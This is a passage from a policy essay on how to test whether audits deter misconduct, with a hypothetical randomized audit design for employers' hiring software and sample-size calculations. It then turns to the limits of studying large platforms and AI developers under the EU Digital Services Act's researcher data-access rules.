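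The choice of cases also limits what we can conclude. Rotterdam and DUO are famous because something had gone wrong and somebody exposed it. Such cases make algorithms look worse than they are on average. They probably also make scrutiny look more effective than it is, since a report that an agency ignored attracts less attention than one that led to an apology and €61 million in compensation.

An agency that quietly removed a doubtful factor from its model for fear of being audited next would not appear in a collection like this. So these cases can't rule out that the Court's audits deterred some agencies.

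## How could one find out whether an audit regime deters?

Nobody can tell whether the Dutch audits deterred other agencies, because nobody measured how those agencies behaved. Most audit programmes have a similar gap, because they measure conduct only by the number of breaches their auditors find. A rise in that number is as ambiguous as the fall at the invented benefit agency.

Suppose a regulator audits every company in an industry each year, and the number of breaches it finds rises from 200 to 300. Three very different explanations could account for the increase.

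| | Real breaches | Detection rate | Breaches found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |
| Year 2, if conduct got worse | 1,500 | 20% | 300 |
| Year 2, if only the auditors got better | 1,000 | 30% | 300 |
| Year 2, if conduct improved and the auditors got much better | 600 | 50% | 300 |

The last row is realistic. In Gujarat, auditors in the new system reported about twice as many readings above the limit as those in the old one, although the factories they audited polluted less. A regulator that looked only at the reports might have cancelled the reform.

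In the Brazilian experiment, the same auditors visited a comparison group at the end. This does not fully solve the problem, because auditees who expected the visit may have hidden more than those who did not.

### A design that would work

In a hypothetical city, 1,500 employers use hiring software. The law requires a person to review any rejected application if the applicant asks, but about 30% of employers ignore such requests.

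The city first draws lots to divide the employers into three groups of 500, with audit rates of 0%, 25% and 100% a year. Olken compared only two rates, and using three would give some idea of whether a cheaper programme deters almost as much. If the city cannot exempt anyone, it can draw lots for the year in which each employer's audits begin, then compare employers already being audited with those still waiting. This is easier to defend politically, but it provides less evidence about long-term effects because no comparison group remains once the last group's audits begin.

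Next, the city tells every employer its audit rate by letter. The letters explain the rule in the same words and differ only in the rate. If only some letters explained the rule, the employers who received them might improve because they had learned what it required. Researchers also ask a sample of employers how likely they think an audit is. If the answers are the same in all three groups, the employers did not believe the letters or did not read them, and the experiment has not tested deterrence.

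The audits begin six months after the letters. Any difference that appears between the groups before then is an effect of implied oversight, as at the benefit agency.

After the first visits, a second lottery can separate the effect of learning from the effect of punishment. Half of the employers with breaches receive a private report and an amnesty, while the others receive the same kind of report and a fine. Both groups learn the same amount from the auditors, so a later difference between them is due to the fine. The city should not mention the amnesty before the visits, because employers who hoped for one would have less to fear.

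Throughout the experiment, researchers measure conduct in all three groups without using the auditors' findings, as Olken's engineers did when they dug up the roads. Here they could send employers applications from invented people, ask for a second look after each rejection, and record whether anyone provides it. The people sending the applications should not know which group an employer is in. The researchers should also withhold individual employers' results from the city, because otherwise their test becomes another audit.

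The researchers also need to track conduct the auditors do not check, such as how employers treat applicants who ask for help with a disability. If audited employers answer more requests for a second look but fewer requests for disability-related help, some of the improvement is displacement.

After two years, the city draws lots again to choose half of the audited employers and tells them it will not audit them for the next three years. The test applications continue. If these employers go back to ignoring requests within weeks, their good conduct depended on expecting an audit. If they keep answering, they have probably learned the rule or set up a routine that survives without the threat. A slow decline is harder to interpret, because staff may be forgetting what they learned or employers may be slow to believe the city's promise. Asking employers again how likely they think an audit is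 would help distinguish between these two explanations.

This design would miss general deterrence if employers with an audit rate of zero also improve after hearing about other employers' fines. To detect that effect, the city could randomly choose some industries to leave entirely unaudited. Researchers could then compare unaudited employers in the audited industries with employers in the unaudited industries. But employers in the same industry tend to behave alike, so the study would need more employers.

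### How many auditees are enough?

For a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether an employer answered a request, the number of auditees needed in each group is roughly

*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² *p*(1 − *p*)/Δ²

Here *p* is the average of the two groups' breach rates and Δ is the difference between them. The 1.96 limits the risk of mistaking chance for an effect to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of Δ.

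If audits cut the breach rate from 30% to 22%, *p* is 0.26 and Δ is 0.08, so each group needs about 470 auditees. The imaginary city has just enough. But if audits cut the rate by only 8% of its original level, as a past audit did for corruption in Brazil, the rate would fall from 30% to 27.6%. Then *p* is 0.288 and Δ is 0.024, so each group needs about 5,600. The effect is less than a third as large, but the study has to be about 12 times as big because the formula divides by Δ².

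A sample of 608 villages was enough for Olken partly because he measured the share of money missing from each road, which provides more information than a yes-or-no measure. Even so, his main estimate was only just distinguishable from zero.

There are far too few large AI companies and platforms for a study of this kind. In November 2026, the European Commission's list of very large platforms and search engines had 28 services from 23 providers, some of which share an owner. Splitting them into two groups would put 14 services in each. Even if audits cut the breach rate from 30% to zero, the formula would require about 22 per group. The Digital Services Act also requires all of these services to have a yearly audit, so researchers could vary only how thorough the audits are or what else a regulator checks.

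Six companies signed the White House accord. If a lottery picked three of them for audits and the audits had no effect, those three would still be the best behaved one time in 20.

### Measuring the same company many times

A single platform makes millions of decisions, so researchers can collect a large sample of cases from it. But cases from one company are not independent, because the same managers and software handle them all.

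*Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* (Hemming, Girling and colleagues, 2011) shows how much adding cases helps when the number of organisations is fixed. This depends on the *intra-cluster correlation*, ρ, which measures how alike cases from the same organisation are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than cases from different organisations, and 1 if they are identical. A study with *k* organisations in each group can succeed only if *k* is greater than *n*ρ, where *n* is the number from the earlier formula. Otherwise, no number of cases will be enough.

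One of their examples is a British trial of support for breastfeeding, with 20 teams of midwives in each group. The trial was designed to detect a rise in breastfeeding from 40% to 50%. With a correlation of 0.005, it needed only 22 women per team. With a correlation of 0.07, which was also realistic, it could not reliably detect a rise of less than 12 percentage points, however many women took part.

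The next table applies the same method to 14 platforms per group and a fall in breaches from 30% to 22%. For each correlation, the middle column shows how much the platforms' breach rates differ before any audit.

| Correlation | Range containing about two-thirds of platforms | Cases needed per platform |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 25% to 35% | 50 |
| 0.02 | 24% to 36% | 100 |
| 0.03 | 22% to 38% | no number is enough |

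Services as different as Wikipedia and TikTok probably vary more than the last row allows. For a fall from 30% to 27.6%, the correlation would have to be below 0.0025, which is hardly plausible.

Measuring each platform before the audits start helps more than adding cases afterwards. If one platform's breach rate is always about 20% and another's is always about 40%, comparing each with its own past removes that stable difference. Events that affect a whole company at once, such as a new owner or a new recommendation system, can still distort the results. With 14 platforms in a group, a few such events could hide an effect of 8 points or create the appearance of one. Observations of Meta, however many, also cannot show how OpenAI would respond to an audit.

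A regulator could also randomize within each platform, choosing half of its duties by lot and announcing that it will test those in depth. With 28 platforms and 20 duties each, that gives 560 combinations to compare. However, displacement could make the audits look effective when they are not. If platforms moved staff from the unchosen duties to the chosen ones, breaches might fall from 30% to 26% on the chosen duties and rise from 30% to 34% on the rest. The gap would be 8 points, but overall conduct would be no better. To detect this, researchers would need some platforms where the regulator had chosen no duties.

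### Who can supply independent measurements?

The easiest data to get come from the companies. Scott and Jahangir describe a searchable library of platforms' risk assessments and audit reports, which makes it easier to compare years. But these documents record only what companies and auditors wrote, and even the figures that platforms must submit can conflict. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish summary reports on content moderation and to explain individual decisions in "statements of reasons". *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026) compared the two and found large discrepancies, including missing statements for decisions that followed reports from trusted flaggers.

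Researchers used to collect much of their own data through free tools, but X withdrew free access for academics in 2023 and Meta closed its CrowdTangle tool the following year (Boutopoulou, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, 2026). Article 40 of the Digital Services Act is supposed to restore researchers' access to data. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, explains its two routes. Under Article 40(12), researchers ask a platform directly for data that is already public. Under Article 40(4), they ask a national regulator to approve them and to request data that only the platform holds.

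Article 40(4) would be more useful for a study of deterrence. Researchers may use it to assess whether platforms' measures against systemic risks work, and internal records could show what a platform did in the months before an audit. Platforms must publish catalogues of their data, but EU rules do not limit researchers to the data listed there.

This route has produced very little so far. Applications opened on 28 October 2025, and regulators had received 49 by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Bruns (2026) reports in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* that regulators had approved none by mid-September, citing a talk by Katrin Weller of the research institute GESIS.

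Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe one of the refusals in *If at first you don't succeed*. Their team applied on the first day for TikTok data on paid political content. Nearly four months later, the Irish regulator told them they had failed five of its seven criteria. They had not proved that they were university researchers, because their documents were not in an official language of the Irish regulator. Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of the blame, but they applied before the regulators had published much guidance, so later applicants may do better. Even so, a study of all 28 services would need a separate application for each, and the Irish regulator would decide 17 of them.

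Access to public data works better, though it varies by platform. TikTok approved about three-quarters of applications and X rejected about three-quarters, according to notes that Bruns took at a conference in March 2026. Of X's €120 million fine, €40 million was for obstructing researchers. X has challenged the decision in court, arguing among other things that the European Commission interpreted Article 40(12) too broadly (Official Journal of the European Union, *Case T-120/26*, 2026). X has nevertheless promised free access, faster decisions and an end to contract terms that forbid eligible researchers to collect public data themselves. The Commission has given it six months to do this, followed by an external audit (European Commission, *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, press release, July 2026). The board of national regulators considered the plan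 insufficient, partly because of its audit measures.

Researchers who get access to platform data still do not see what users see. For *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) ran one test account on Instagram and one on TikTok during election campaigns. They saved more than 4,000 posts that the platforms showed them, then looked for the same posts in the official research tools. Meta's tool left out 49% of the Instagram posts because the accounts behind them had too few followers. Roughly a fifth of the TikTok posts, and about two fifths of the political ones, became unavailable within weeks. TikTok's tool also supplied only 32 of the 186 pieces of information that a user's browser receives with each post. Two accounts are a small sample, and both companies have since changed their rules.

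These gaps would seriously damage a study of deterrence. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, note that the missing information includes labels showing that a platform has moderated a post or reduced its reach, and an auditor would want to check that conduct. They also report that Meta has changed its definition of public data three times since it launched the tool. If Meta changed it again during an experiment, harmful posts could disappear from the researchers' data while remaining in users' feeds, and Meta's conduct would seem to have improved.

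Test accounts avoid this problem because they record what the platform delivers. They are the best independent measure for platforms in 2026, and researchers can run the same kind of account on every service before, during and after an audit. They cannot show how quickly staff deal with a real user's complaint or what happens to private messages. X has promised only to stop forbidding this kind of data collection in its contracts, so it could still block the accounts by technical means.

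Article 40 covers ChatGPT, which is on the Commission's list, but not a developer like Anthropic, which has no service there. Outsiders can test any model once it is on sale, but only the company's own records show whether staff ran a promised safety test before release. A regulator could require developers to store those records securely and let researchers open a random sample a few years later, with no penalty for developers whatever the researchers find. Knowing that someone might eventually read the records could improve developers' conduct in every group and make the effect of an audit look smaller. The comparison would still be informative, because only some developers would also expect an auditor who could report a skipped test before release.
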